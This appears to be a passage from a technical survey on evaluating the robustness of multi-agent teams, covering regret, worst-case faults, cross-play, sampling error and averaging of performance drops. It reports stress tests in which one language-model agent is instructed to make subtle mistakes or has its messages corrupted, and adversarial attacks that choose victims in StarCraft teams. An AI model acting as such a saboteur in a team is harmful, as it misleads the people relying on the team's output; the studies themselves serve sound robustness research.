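When 8% of lines are wrong, it makes no difference whether the errors are spread over many messages or concentrated in a few. At 12%, the teams lose 17.2 points if the errors are spread out and 11.0 if they are concentrated. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other agents notice a message full of mistakes more easily and ask for corrections.

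Counting faulty agents has a similar weakness, because the effect also depends on which agents are faulty. One of the teams, AgentVerse, solved 16% of a set of maths problems when its solver was told to make subtle mistakes. With a second faulty agent, it solved 14% if that agent was the critic, but 2% if it was the planner.

An unfamiliar partner may cause trouble without making any errors. If two robots meet in a corridor and one has learned to keep left while the other has learned to keep right, they block each other, even though their habits differ only for a moment. A partner that takes another route around the building may behave differently all day without causing any trouble. The share of actions that differ is therefore a poor measure of severity, and it cannot be converted into a number of faulty agents.

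### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

If four agents contribute equally to a score and one is disabled, the team loses 25% of the score whatever the others do. A team with a normalised performance drop of 30% has therefore lost only 5 of the remaining 75 percentage points through poor adaptation, and has achieved 93% of the score that was still possible.

Let P(f) be the team's score under a fault f, and V*(f) the best score that the working agents could achieve under the same fault. The difference is the regret:

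regret(f) = V*(f) − P(f)

In the example, the regret is 75 − 70 = 5 points. The total loss then splits into an unavoidable part and an avoidable one:

P(0) − P(f) = [P(0) − V*(f)] + [V*(f) − P(f)]

This split works well only if the intact team was already doing as well as it could. In AgentComm-Bench's search task, the communicating teams find 26.8% of the targets when up to about 50% is possible. Three agents that divided the grid sensibly could find up to 37.5%, which is more than the intact team of four finds now. The "unavoidable" loss from disabling one agent would then be negative. It is safer to compare the best possible scores with and without the fault:

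unavoidable loss = V*(0) − V*(f)

For the search task this is about 12.5 points. The rest of a team's loss is the increase in its regret, regret(f) − regret(0).

For a single fault, V*(f) is the same for every method, so ranking methods by regret gives the same order as ranking them by P(f). Regret is more useful for comparing different faults, or for judging whether a better method could still help.

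If a hostile agent makes a task unwinnable, every method looks equally fragile. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, found that their StarCraft battles became unwinnable once an adversary controlled one unit. They therefore gave the team an extra unit, for example four marines against three. The extra unit makes differences between methods visible, but the results are for teams with a spare member.

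Estimating V*(f) takes a lot of compute because researchers usually have to train a new team for every fault. A team of ten can lose one agent in 10 ways and two agents in 45. Using five training seeds for each case requires 275 training runs, compared with five for the method being tested. If the fault is a hostile agent, researchers also have to retrain its policy against each new team.

Training may not find the best policy for the reference team, in which case the measured regret is too low. If the same agent was always broken during that training, the reference team also has an advantage over a deployed team, because it doesn't have to work out which agent failed. Part of the deployed team's regret then comes from not knowing this.

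An easier approach is to look for any change that helps under the fault. One of Huang and colleagues' teams, Self-collaboration, has an analyst, a coder and a tester. It solved 76.2% of the programming problems when all three worked properly and 43.3% when the coder was told to make subtle mistakes. Telling the agents to challenge one another's work raised the second score to 70.7%. At least 27.4 of the 32.9 percentage points lost were therefore avoidable without adding an agent, provided that the new instructions did not make the coder less faulty. Adding an inspector as well raised the score to 75.0%, but a team with an extra member has a different V*(f).

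### Which agent fails

A team of N agents has N scores for the failure of a single agent, and testers can summarise them in two ways:

average case = (1/N) · Σᵢ P(agent i fails)

worst case = lowest P(agent i fails)

Suppose a team of four agents scores 70 when any one of three agents fails, but 10 when the fourth fails, because the fourth relays all the messages. The worst case is 10 and the average is 55, which is the expected score if every agent is equally likely to fail. If one robot has a less reliable motor, the score for its failure should get more weight in the average. The worst case is more relevant when an attacker can choose which agent fails or when the operator has to guarantee a minimum score. A paper that has measured the score for each agent's failure can report both the average and the worst case without running more experiments.

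Li, Xu and colleagues report the average result across different choices of hostile agents. They make each agent hostile in turn, train a new adversary against the frozen team each time, and repeat this for five training seeds. For two hostile agents, they sample five cases at random, which may miss the most damaging pair.

Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the most damaging victim instead. Their method, RTCA, starts at every time step with 400 candidate combinations of victims and harmful actions. It repeatedly mixes them and keeps those with the lowest estimated future reward for the team. It then alters the victims' observations slightly to push them towards the chosen actions. The rival attacks pick new victims at random at every step. Against a team of eight units of two types, which won 90% of its battles without disturbance, the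 win rates over 32 battles were:

| Attack | One victim | Two victims |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94% | 94% |
| One gradient step | 65% | 13% |
| Twenty gradient steps | 61% | 19% |
| RTCA | 32% | 0% |

RTCA's success is partly due to its choice of actions. It picks actions that hurt the team, whereas the gradient attacks only push victims away from their preferred actions. Combining RTCA's choice of actions with random victims would separate this effect from that of victim choice. The choice of victim probably matters too, since RTCA had less of an advantage against eight identical marines. With one victim, that team won 84% of its battles against RTCA but only 77% against PAAD, a learned attack with random victims. Because RTCA can switch victims at every step, it resembles an agile attacker more than it does a robot that breaks down and stays broken.

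Yuan and colleagues use learned attackers for both training and testing. Their training method, ROMANCE, keeps a varied collection of attackers that learn which agent to disturb and when. An attack forces the victim to take the action that its own network rates lowest. On a StarCraft map with five units per team, and up to eight attacks per battle in training, the win rates were:

| Training method | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacks |
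|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8% | 78.8% | 26.7% |
| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 89.1% | 81.6% |

The ordinary team lost 15% of its clean score under random attacks and 71% under learned ones. ROMANCE also held up better when the learned attackers could attack 14 times, winning 41.5% of battles, compared with 2.8% for ordinary QMIX.

This test favours ROMANCE, because the attackers came from separate runs of the process ROMANCE itself uses to generate attackers. Random attacks also did more damage than these learned ones to at least one team. On a map with three marines, the ROMANCE team won 78.1% of battles under random attacks and 89.7% under learned ones. Either the random attacks were more numerous, or attackers from other runs did not exploit this team's weaknesses.

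MARTA, the training method of Mguni and colleagues, has a "Switcher" that learns which agent should fail and when. Each fault carries a penalty, which encourages the Switcher to save faults for critical moments. The tests vary which agent fails, whether the faulty actions are random or deliberately harmful, how often faults occur, and whether training used the same faults. MARTA did about as well as EIR, an earlier robust method, when the same agent failed in training and testing, and better than EIR when any agent could fail during the test. The second test changes both which agent fails and whether the team had trained for it, so we can't tell which change gave MARTA its advantage.

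MARTA's largest reported gain is 116.7%, from a StarCraft team of three in which one unit could lose control at 40% of time steps. The average reward rose from 2.57 to 5.57. However, the results cover only three training seeds, and the standard deviation of the original method's reward was 3.14, larger than the 3.00 increase. The percentage also compares two methods under faults, so it doesn't show how far either method's score fell from its score without faults.

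### Teams of language models

Huang and colleagues' main experiment compares three ways of organising a team. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. A hierarchical team combines the two, for example with two debaters and a judge who decides. Two existing systems represent each structure, and all the agents run on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

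Besides the programming problems, the tasks were 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. One agent at a time was faulty. Either its instructions told it to make subtle mistakes, or another program replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. Averaged over both models and both types of fault, the scores out of 100 were:

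| Structure | Clean score | Score with a faulty agent | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |

The losses of 23.7%, 10.5% and 5.5% in the paper's abstract are points, not shares of the clean score. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the top agent in a hierarchy, which receives several versions of the same answer and can therefore reject a bad one.

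In these tests, however, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was always a debater or a solver, never the judge. A fault higher up can do more damage. MetaGPT, a linear team with five roles, solved 50.0% of the programming problems with no faulty agent, 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. The hierarchical teams' loss of 5.5 points may therefore be well below their worst case.

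The systems also differ in size as well as structure. One faulty agent is half of Camel, a flat team of two, but a fifth of MetaGPT, a linear team of five. In three of the four tasks, these were the only flat and linear teams. A better-controlled test compared two teams of four agents, one with a leader and one without. On maths problems, the score of the team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the type of fault, and the other team's score fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. If this test used the same 50 questions, the losses were three or four questions for the team with a leader and four or six for the other, which is too small a difference to show whether a leader makes a team more robust.

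A single working agent is a useful baseline here. With GPT-4o, it scored 60.5 on average and the teams scored 65.8. With a faulty member, the teams scored 50.3 or 57.2, which is worse than the single agent. Occasionally a fault helped, as when an obvious injected error led the agents to recheck some code and fix an older mistake too.

These early results were first posted in 2024, and both models are now long out of date. Better models may not always make teams more robust. When the faulty agent was instructed to make subtle mistakes, GPT-4o teams lost 18.2 points and GPT-3.5 teams lost 11.4, probably because GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions more reliably. With Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical teams again lost the least, but the ranking of the other two structures depended on the type of fault.

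### Unfamiliar partners

Many teams learn by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Such agents can develop private habits that fail with anyone else. To detect this, researchers train the same algorithm several times and mix agents from different runs. If J(i, j) is the score when an agent from run i works with one from run j, then

self-play score = average of J(i, i)

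cross-play score = average of J(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Suppose four training runs produce two robots that keep left in the corridor and two that keep right. Each robot passes its own copy every time, so the self-play score is 100%. Each robot shares its habit with only one of the three robots from other runs, so the cross-play score is 33%.

Researchers also use cross-play to compare algorithms by pairing their agents with one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *ZSC-Eval* that the test partners may resemble those that one of the algorithms trained with, which gives it an unfair advantage. They also point out that average scores ignore how capable each partner is, so a low score may mean that the agent adapted badly or that no agent could have achieved much with that partner.

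Their toolkit therefore trains a best response to each test partner, meaning the policy that scores highest with that partner:

BR(b) = the policy π that maximises J(π, b)

Best-response proximity measures how close the tested agent comes to this standard. As a ratio, it is

proximity(π, b) = J(π, b) / J(BR(b), b)

Here is an invented example with a capable partner, A, and a weak one, B:

| Agent | Score with A | Score with B | Average score | Average proximity |
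|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each partner | 20 | 4 | 12 | 100% |
| Agent X | 16 | 1 | 8.5 | 53% |
| Agent Y | 12 | 4 | 8 | 80% |

X has the higher average score because it does well with the capable partner, while Y has the higher proximity because it achieves the best score possible with the weak one. The average score is the better guide if the agent will meet both partners equally often and only output matters. Proximity is better for judging how well the agent adapts.

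Proximity is closely related to regret and has the same practical problems. It requires training a best response for every partner, and if that training produces a suboptimal policy, the tested agent's score is too high and can exceed 100%. The best response has also trained with the partner, while the tested agent is paired with it for the first time.

The choice of partners matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues create candidates by adding rewards or penalties for particular events in a game to the normal team reward, which keeps the partners from sabotaging the task. They then select partners whose best responses differ, because two partners may behave differently but require the same response. To measure this variety, they describe each best response by a vector θ that counts events in the game, and calculate

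diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

For two unit vectors at an angle α, the determinant is 1 − cos²α. It is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they share no events.

The same idea could help grade how unfamiliar a partner is. Comparing the best responses to the new and old partners would give little weight to a different route around the building. Event counts could still miss the corridor problem unless keeping left and keeping right counted as separate events.

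## Sampling error and averaging across conditions

Every score in a robustness test comes from a limited number of runs, so a performance drop has a margin of error even if the formula suits the task. Most papers also average over several tasks or disturbances, and the result depends on whether the scores are averaged before the drop is computed or the drops are averaged afterward, and on how each condition is weighted.

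### Test episodes and training seeds

A score varies partly because the test episodes differ, for example in where the targets lie and which messages are lost. Learned methods also vary through training, because the same algorithm starts from different random network weights and explores differently with each training seed, which produces a different policy. Scripted methods like those in AgentComm-Bench have no training run, so only their episodes vary.

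If a tester trains n policies and runs each of them for m episodes, the variance of the average score is

variance = V_seed / n + V_episode / (n · m)

V_seed is the variance between the policies' true average scores, and V_episode is the variance between episodes of a single policy. Extra episodes reduce only the part that comes from episodes. Suppose that policies differ by a standard deviation of 10 points and episodes by 30:

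| Policies | Episodes for each | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.8 points |

A tester with only one policy can't estimate V_seed. The spread between that policy's 1,000 episodes would suggest a standard error of about 1 point, a tenth of its true value. Testers may be tempted to use only one policy because running a frozen policy takes much less compute than training another. A single policy is enough if an operator plans to deploy that exact policy, but its results are weak evidence about the algorithm that produced it.

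Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how many training runs are needed to compare algorithms. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, scored every run over 100 test episodes, and then drew smaller samples of runs to see how much the results changed. Comparisons based on the usual summary, the median score across games, needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. Many researchers had believed that 20 or 30 would be plenty, and earlier papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five.

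Using the same training seeds for every algorithm does not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not show how the algorithms would do with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may happen to suit one of them.

Gorsane and colleagues (2022) extended this kind of advice to teams in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They examined the evaluation methods of 75 papers on cooperative learning from 2016 to 2022 and proposed a common protocol. They argue that sound practice for single agents often carries over directly, because a cooperative team shares one reward. The advice has changed little since then, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a result from one seed is an "anecdote".

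### The margin of error of a performance drop

The normalised performance drop is 1 − R, where R = P(σ) / P(0) is the share of the clean score that remains. Both scores contain sampling error. As long as the clean score is large compared with its own error, the variance of R is approximately

Var(R) ≈ R² · [ Var(P(σ)) / P(σ)² + Var(P(0)) / P(0)² − 2 · Cov(P(σ), P(0)) / (P(σ) · P(0)) ]

NPD has the same variance as R, because subtracting R from 1 doesn't change its spread. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the episodes or policies that do well in clean conditions also tend to do well under the disturbance.

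The 30 episodes of AgentComm-Bench's navigation task contain 360 waypoints, 12 in each. If each waypoint were an independent trial, a score p would have a variance of p(1 − p) / 360. For Full-Comm, this gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the clean score of 96.7% and 1.6 points for the 10.0% at 80% packet loss. With the covariance set to zero,

standard error of NPD = 0.103 · √(0.0250 + 0.0001) = 0.016

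Full-Comm's NPD is therefore 89.7%, give or take 1.6 points. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Case | Clean score | Disturbed score | NPD | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Comm, 80% loss | 96.7% | 10.0% | 89.7% | 1.6 points |
| Full-Comm, 40% loss | 96.7% | 55.0% | 43.1% | 2.8 points |
| ResilientComm, 40% loss | 96.7% | 86.1% | 11.0% | 2.1 points |
| ResilientComm with half-length messages, 40% loss | 34.2% | 31.9% | 6.7% | 9.9 points |
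| A method that reaches 3.6% with or without the disturbance | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0% | 39 points |

NPD is very imprecise when the clean score is low. The method in the last row reaches only 13 of 360 waypoints, so reaching a few more or fewer by chance changes the ratio a lot. The approximation is also poor here because the errors are lopsided. A calculation with logarithms gives a 95% interval for the method's NPD from about −113% to 53%. The apparent improvement in ResilientComm's NPD with half-length messages is less than half of that improvement's standard error.

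Bansal and Gangwani's comparison of channels also has too few episodes. At 80% loss, Full-Comm reached 10.0% of waypoints (36) when losses were independent and 8.3% (30) when they came in bursts. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. If the true difference is that small, a tester would need roughly 200 episodes in each condition for it to be twice its standard error.

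All these errors are too small, because the results for waypoints in the same episode are not independent. An agent visits its waypoints in order, so one that never finds the first can't reach the other two, and a burst of losses can make it miss several in a row. If the results of any two waypoints in an episode have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 11ρ. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the error of Full-Comm's NPD at 80% loss from 1.6 to 2.4 points, and 0.3 would raise it to 3.4.

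The correction matters most for ResilientComm's 10-point lead over Full-Comm when bursts remove 40% of messages. The lead is 2.8 standard errors if waypoints are independent, 1.9 if ρ is 0.1, and 1.4 if ρ is 0.3.

A tester can avoid guessing ρ by scoring each episode and using the spread of those 30 scores. Bansal and Gangwani draw their robustness curves with a band of one standard deviation, which shows how much single episodes vary. The standard error of the mean is √30, or about 5.5, times smaller, so overlapping bands do not mean that two methods are tied. Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish whether the methods differ either, so a tester should calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

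### Paired episodes and the bootstrap

Testers can often reduce the error by using the same starting positions and targets for the clean and disturbed runs. An easy layout then raises both scores, and part of the luck cancels in the ratio. AgentComm-Bench uses random seeds 42 to 71 for its 30 episodes. Packet loss doesn't affect its silent team, which sends no messages, so with the same seeds that team's clean and disturbed episodes are identical. The covariance then equals the variance, so the terms in the formula cancel and the standard error falls from 39 points to zero.

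Pairing helps much less when the clean score is precise. Even a perfect correlation would only reduce the error of Full-Comm's NPD at 80% loss from 1.6 to 1.5 points, because nearly all of that error comes from the disturbed score.

Sharing test seeds in this way cancels variation between layouts, whereas fixing the training seeds still leaves the tester with only a few policies from each algorithm.

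The bootstrap estimates the error without a formula. For a scripted method with 30 paired episodes, it works as follows:

1. Draw 30 episodes at random from the original 30, allowing repeats.
2. For each episode drawn, take both its clean and its disturbed score.
3. Average the clean scores, average the disturbed scores, and calculate the NPD.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting NPDs is the interval.

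Keeping each pair together preserves the covariance. For a learned method, the tester should draw whole training runs and keep each run's results together, because drawing from a pooled list of episodes would treat 1,000 episodes of one policy as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the algorithm.

The bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of runs. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only 10 different combinations, compared with 126 for five runs and 92,378 for ten. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, while ten runs gave good intervals for averages over many games. They resample runs separately within each game, so every resample includes every game. This stratified bootstrap works better than bootstrapping a single task because it combines the runs from all the games.

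*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default but notes that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. Student's t interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs, can be narrower if the scores roughly fit its assumptions. Scores don't fit those assumptions when most policies succeed and a few fail completely.

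Testing many conditions also raises the chance of a false positive. AgentComm-Bench has 18 combinations of task and impairment. If two methods were equally good in all of them, 18 independent comparisons at the 5% level would still have a 60% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, or a method that limits the expected share of significant results that are false.

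### The margin of error of an area

The area under a robustness curve is a weighted average of scores, so its variance is

Var(AURC) = Σₖ wₖ² · Var(P(σₖ)) + 2 · Σ_{j<k} wⱼ · wₖ · Cov(P(σⱼ), P(σₖ))

With three evenly spaced severities, the trapezoid rule gives weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. Full-Comm's average height under packet loss is 54.2%, with a standard error of 1.4 points if the three sets of episodes are independent. Dividing by the clean score gives 56.0%, and the standard error is still about 1.4 points. The same ratio for bursts is 57.3%, which is 1.3 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is 2.0 points. ResilientComm's lead of 19.2 points with independent losses is about ten times its standard error.

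Running fresh episodes at each of eleven severities would reduce the error of the curve's average height to about 0.7 points, because chance errors at different severities partly cancel. Using the same layouts at every severity reduces this cancellation, since an easy set of layouts raises the whole curve, and in the extreme case the error would be about 2 points. Shared layouts make the measured drop more precise, but they can make the curve's height less precise.

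Testing at only three severities understates ResilientComm's clean-normalised area by about 3 points, which is already more than the sampling error of 1.2 points. Running more episodes at the same three severities does not correct this understatement.

### AgentPerturb and its clean scores

AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues' October 2026 study of ten language models working as single agents, shows how sampling error and averaging affect results. Each of its twelve families of perturbation combines one of three faults (missing, redundant or incorrect information) with one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, earlier conversation context, or the tool descriptions.

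A language model chose and wrote the edits, and another checked that each task still had the same goal and could still be solved. When information was missing, the agent could succeed by asking a simulated user for it. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, so each model had 25 clean episodes and 300 disturbed ones per benchmark, with a single attempt at each. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon's tasks are pass or fail. The results were:

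| Model | APEX-Agents clean | APEX-Agents perturbed | NPD | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
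| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score and resulting NPD | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The clean scores are much less precise than the perturbed ones because they come from a twelfth as many episodes. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% on Toolathlon under perturbation, but GLM-5.2 solved four clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max solved three. That one task accounts for the difference between their NPDs of 55.6% and 40.8%. Xu and colleagues call GLM-5.2 the least robust model on Toolathlon, but with one fewer clean success it would have tied with Qwen3.8-Max, and Hunyuan-3-High would have come last. Repeating each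 clean task three more times would add only 75 episodes per model and make the clean scores much more reliable.

GPT-5.6-Sol's clean Toolathlon score of 34.0% probably includes additional runs. It would equal 8.5 successes on 25 pass-or-fail tasks, which is impossible with a single attempt at each task.

The 300 perturbed episodes are not independent, because they are twelve versions of each of 25 tasks. To generalize beyond those tasks, a bootstrap should resample tasks and keep each task's thirteen episodes (twelve perturbed and one unperturbed) together. This would still not account for how the tasks were selected. The study includes only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks that completed every run within the computing budget. If slow tasks are also more fragile, the average drop would be larger on the full benchmark.

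### Averages of ratios

AgentPerturb's average loss on Toolathlon is 26.4% if one averages the models' scores first and then calculates the NPD. Averaging the ten NPDs instead gives 29.9%. The two differ because

Σ(Cᵢ − Pᵢ) / ΣCᵢ = Σ(Cᵢ · NPDᵢ) / ΣCᵢ

where Cᵢ and Pᵢ are model i's clean and perturbed scores. A ratio of averages is thus a weighted average of the NPDs, with each model's clean score as its weight. GPT-5.6-Sol counts almost three times as much as Qwen3.8-Max. On Toolathlon the weaker models tend to lose larger shares, so giving every model equal weight raises the average. On APEX-Agents there is little such pattern, and the two methods give 21.8% and 21.6%. The gap between the benchmarks is 4.6 points with ratios of averages and 8.3 with averages of ratios.

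The ratio of averages measures the share of the models' combined successes that disappeared, while the average of ratios measures the loss of a typical model. An average of ratios is more vulnerable to noisy clean scores. If a model's true clean score is 16% and its perturbed score is 7.1%, it keeps 44% of its clean score. One clean success too few raises the estimate to 59%, and one too many lowers it to 36%. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate, so the average of many such ratios is too high.

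The same choice arises with training seeds. If four policies fall from 90 to 60 and a fifth, which failed to learn the task, goes from 5 to 8, the average of their NPDs is 15%. The NPD of their average scores is 32%, which describes the algorithm's total loss much better.

Computer engineers argued in the 1980s about whether to normalise results before averaging them. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against taking the arithmetic mean of normalised results. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 20 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 80. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so Y seems 25% slower. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 2 and 0.5, which have the same mean, so X seems 25% slower. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, which is 1 in both cases.

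Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong", because it is not proportional to the time the work takes. Suppose computer X finishes two programs in a total of 60 seconds and computer Y needs 90. If the first program makes up 60% of the workload and the second 40%, the weighted arithmetic mean is 28 seconds for X and 38 for Y, but the weighted geometric mean is 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, so the slower computer looks faster. Smith advised adding up the times, with weights that match the real workload, and normalising only at the end.

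Combining scores before calculating the drop works well for robustness when the scores share a unit. A delivery company, for example, can add up the parcels from all its districts and then calculate one performance drop. This doesn't work for AgentComm-Bench's three tasks, because an F1 score, a share of waypoints and a share of targets have no meaningful sum. Averaging Full-Comm's three NPDs gives 42.8%, and averaging its scores first gives 46.5%, but neither figure describes a real quantity of work. Reporting the tasks separately is safer. A geometric mean of the shares retained has the further drawback that a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero.

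### Mean, worst case and interquartile mean

A tester who has scores for several disturbances must also decide how much a bad one should count. At maximum severity, Full-Comm reaches 65.8% of navigation waypoints under latency, 52.2% under asynchronous updates, 10.0% under packet loss, 3.6% under bandwidth collapse and 2.5% under stale memory. Its published average NPD implies about 49% under conflicting evidence. The main summaries of these six scores are:

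| Summary | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31% | Expected score if all six are equally likely |
| Worst case | 2.5% | Score under the most damaging one |
| 10% quantile | About 3% | A level near the bottom of the range |
| Interquartile mean | About 29% | Average after dropping the highest and lowest quarter |

With six conditions, a low quantile is almost the same as the worst case. A low quantile is more useful with dozens of conditions, when the lowest score may be due to chance.

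Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for combining runs and games, because one extraordinary game can't dominate it and it needs fewer runs than the median. When scores are combined across disturbances, however, an extreme score may be the failure the test was meant to find. A team that scores 80 under seven disturbances and 10 under an eighth has an interquartile mean of 80, the same as a team that scores 80 under all eight. The interquartile mean is more suitable for combining training seeds within one condition, though the tester should still report how many policies failed completely.

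The lowest measured score tends to underestimate worst-case performance. Suppose twelve disturbances are equally harmful and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the twelve scores will on average be about 5 points below the true score. The gap grows with the number of disturbances, so a method can look less robust only because it faced more tests. Testers can avoid this bias by using one set of episodes to find the worst disturbance and a fresh set to measure performance under it.

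Choosing the best result, unlike averaging, increases the influence of sampling error. Li and colleagues saved the version of each policy with the best combined clean, robustness and resilience scores during training, and found that these versions did significantly better than the final ones. Part of that gain may be luck if they used the same evaluations to choose the policies and to compare them.

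### How much each condition counts

An average with equal weights depends on which conditions the benchmark's designer included. In AgentComm-Bench's perception task, four impairments do no harm and two each cause a drop of 85.4%, so the average drop is 28.5%. Adding another harmless impairment would lower it to 24.4%, even if every team performed exactly as before. Similarly, AgentPerturb gives missing information a third of the weight because it is one of three fault types, whether or not it accounts for a third of real faults.

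Weighting conditions by how often they occur in deployment can reverse a decision. In AgentComm-Bench's search task, communicating teams find 26.8% of targets in clean conditions and 8.7% under the worst stale memory, while the silent team finds 20.7% in both. If the two conditions are weighted equally, communicating teams average 17.8%, which is worse than staying silent. If stale memory affects only 10% of missions, they average 25.0%, which is better. Communication improves the average as long as stale memory affects less than about 34% of missions. An operator who doesn't know the exact share can still judge whether it is likely to be above or below that threshold.

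Rewards on different scales need a common unit before anyone can weight them. For their correlations, Li and colleagues subtract a task's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (R − mean for the task) / standard deviation for the task

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the trained models under all conditions, along with untrained models. Using z-scores stops tasks with large rewards from dominating, but a model's z-score depends on the other models in the pool. Adding very poor models would widen the spread and make the differences between good ones look smaller. A z-score of zero only means average performance, so z-scores can't be used to calculate an NPD.

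To compare training settings, Li and colleagues instead use the untrained model as a floor:

relative change = (R_setting − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained)

If the untrained model earns 20, the default settings earn 70 and a new setting earns 80, the change is (80 − 70) / (70 − 20) = 20%. This percentage can become very large when the default settings barely improve on the untrained model. Li and colleagues therefore give each task equal weight and apply 5% winsorisation, which replaces the most extreme values with a cut-off value instead of deleting them. This keeps one task from dominating the average, but it also makes a rare collapse look milder than it was.

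In *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine different measures, such as reward and number of collisions. They use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to express how much each measure fluctuates when the environment changes. To weight the measures, they compare how each one ranks the strategies and treat the agreement between those rankings as a game. An existing method, α-Rank, turns this game into weights, which they blend with weights chosen by experts.

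The coefficient of variation removes the units, but on its own it rewards consistency regardless of how high the scores are. A team that scores 10 in every environment has a coefficient of zero, while one that scores 80, 60 and 40 has a coefficient of 27%, although it is better in every environment. Weighting measures by agreement could give collisions little weight, even though they are the only measure of safety, if reward, speed and targets found all rank the strategies the same way and collisions rank them differently. The experts' weights can correct this, but the final score then depends on how much those weights count.

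## Whether the ranking of methods holds as conditions worsen

Researchers often choose the method that scores best in clean tests and then deploy it in worse conditions. This works only if that method is still the best, or nearly so, under disturbance. To check, a tester ranks the methods by mean score at each severity and compares the rankings.

If two methods swap ranks between two severities, their robustness curves cross somewhere in between. In AgentComm-Bench's equal-bandwidth navigation test, Full-Comm leads ResilientComm by 55.0% to 31.9% at 40% packet loss, but ResilientComm leads by 11.4% to 10.0% at 80%. Straight lines between these scores cross at about 78% loss. The crossing is far from certain, because ResilientComm's 1.4-point lead at 80% is smaller than the lead's standard error of about 2.3 points. A test can also miss a reversal if two curves cross twice between neighbouring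 severities, because the ranking is then the same at both.

### How often an order can reverse

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the perturbation size grows. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are some data and two classifiers such that one makes fewer errors at every size in the first set and the other makes fewer at every size in the second.

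The proof places each input close to the decision boundary of only one classifier. Here is a small version with nine inputs. Both classifiers get all nine right when nothing disturbs them. An attacker can fool classifier A on one input with a change of 0.5 and on two more with a change of 2.5. Fooling B on two inputs takes a change of 1.5, and on two more a change of 3.5:

| Largest change allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
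|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors by B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

B is better at sizes 1 and 3, and A is better at sizes 2 and 4. Adding more inputs in the same pattern can produce any number of reversals.

The theorem says what is possible, not what is common, so Risse and colleagues also tested real classifiers. They compared five ways of training a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255:

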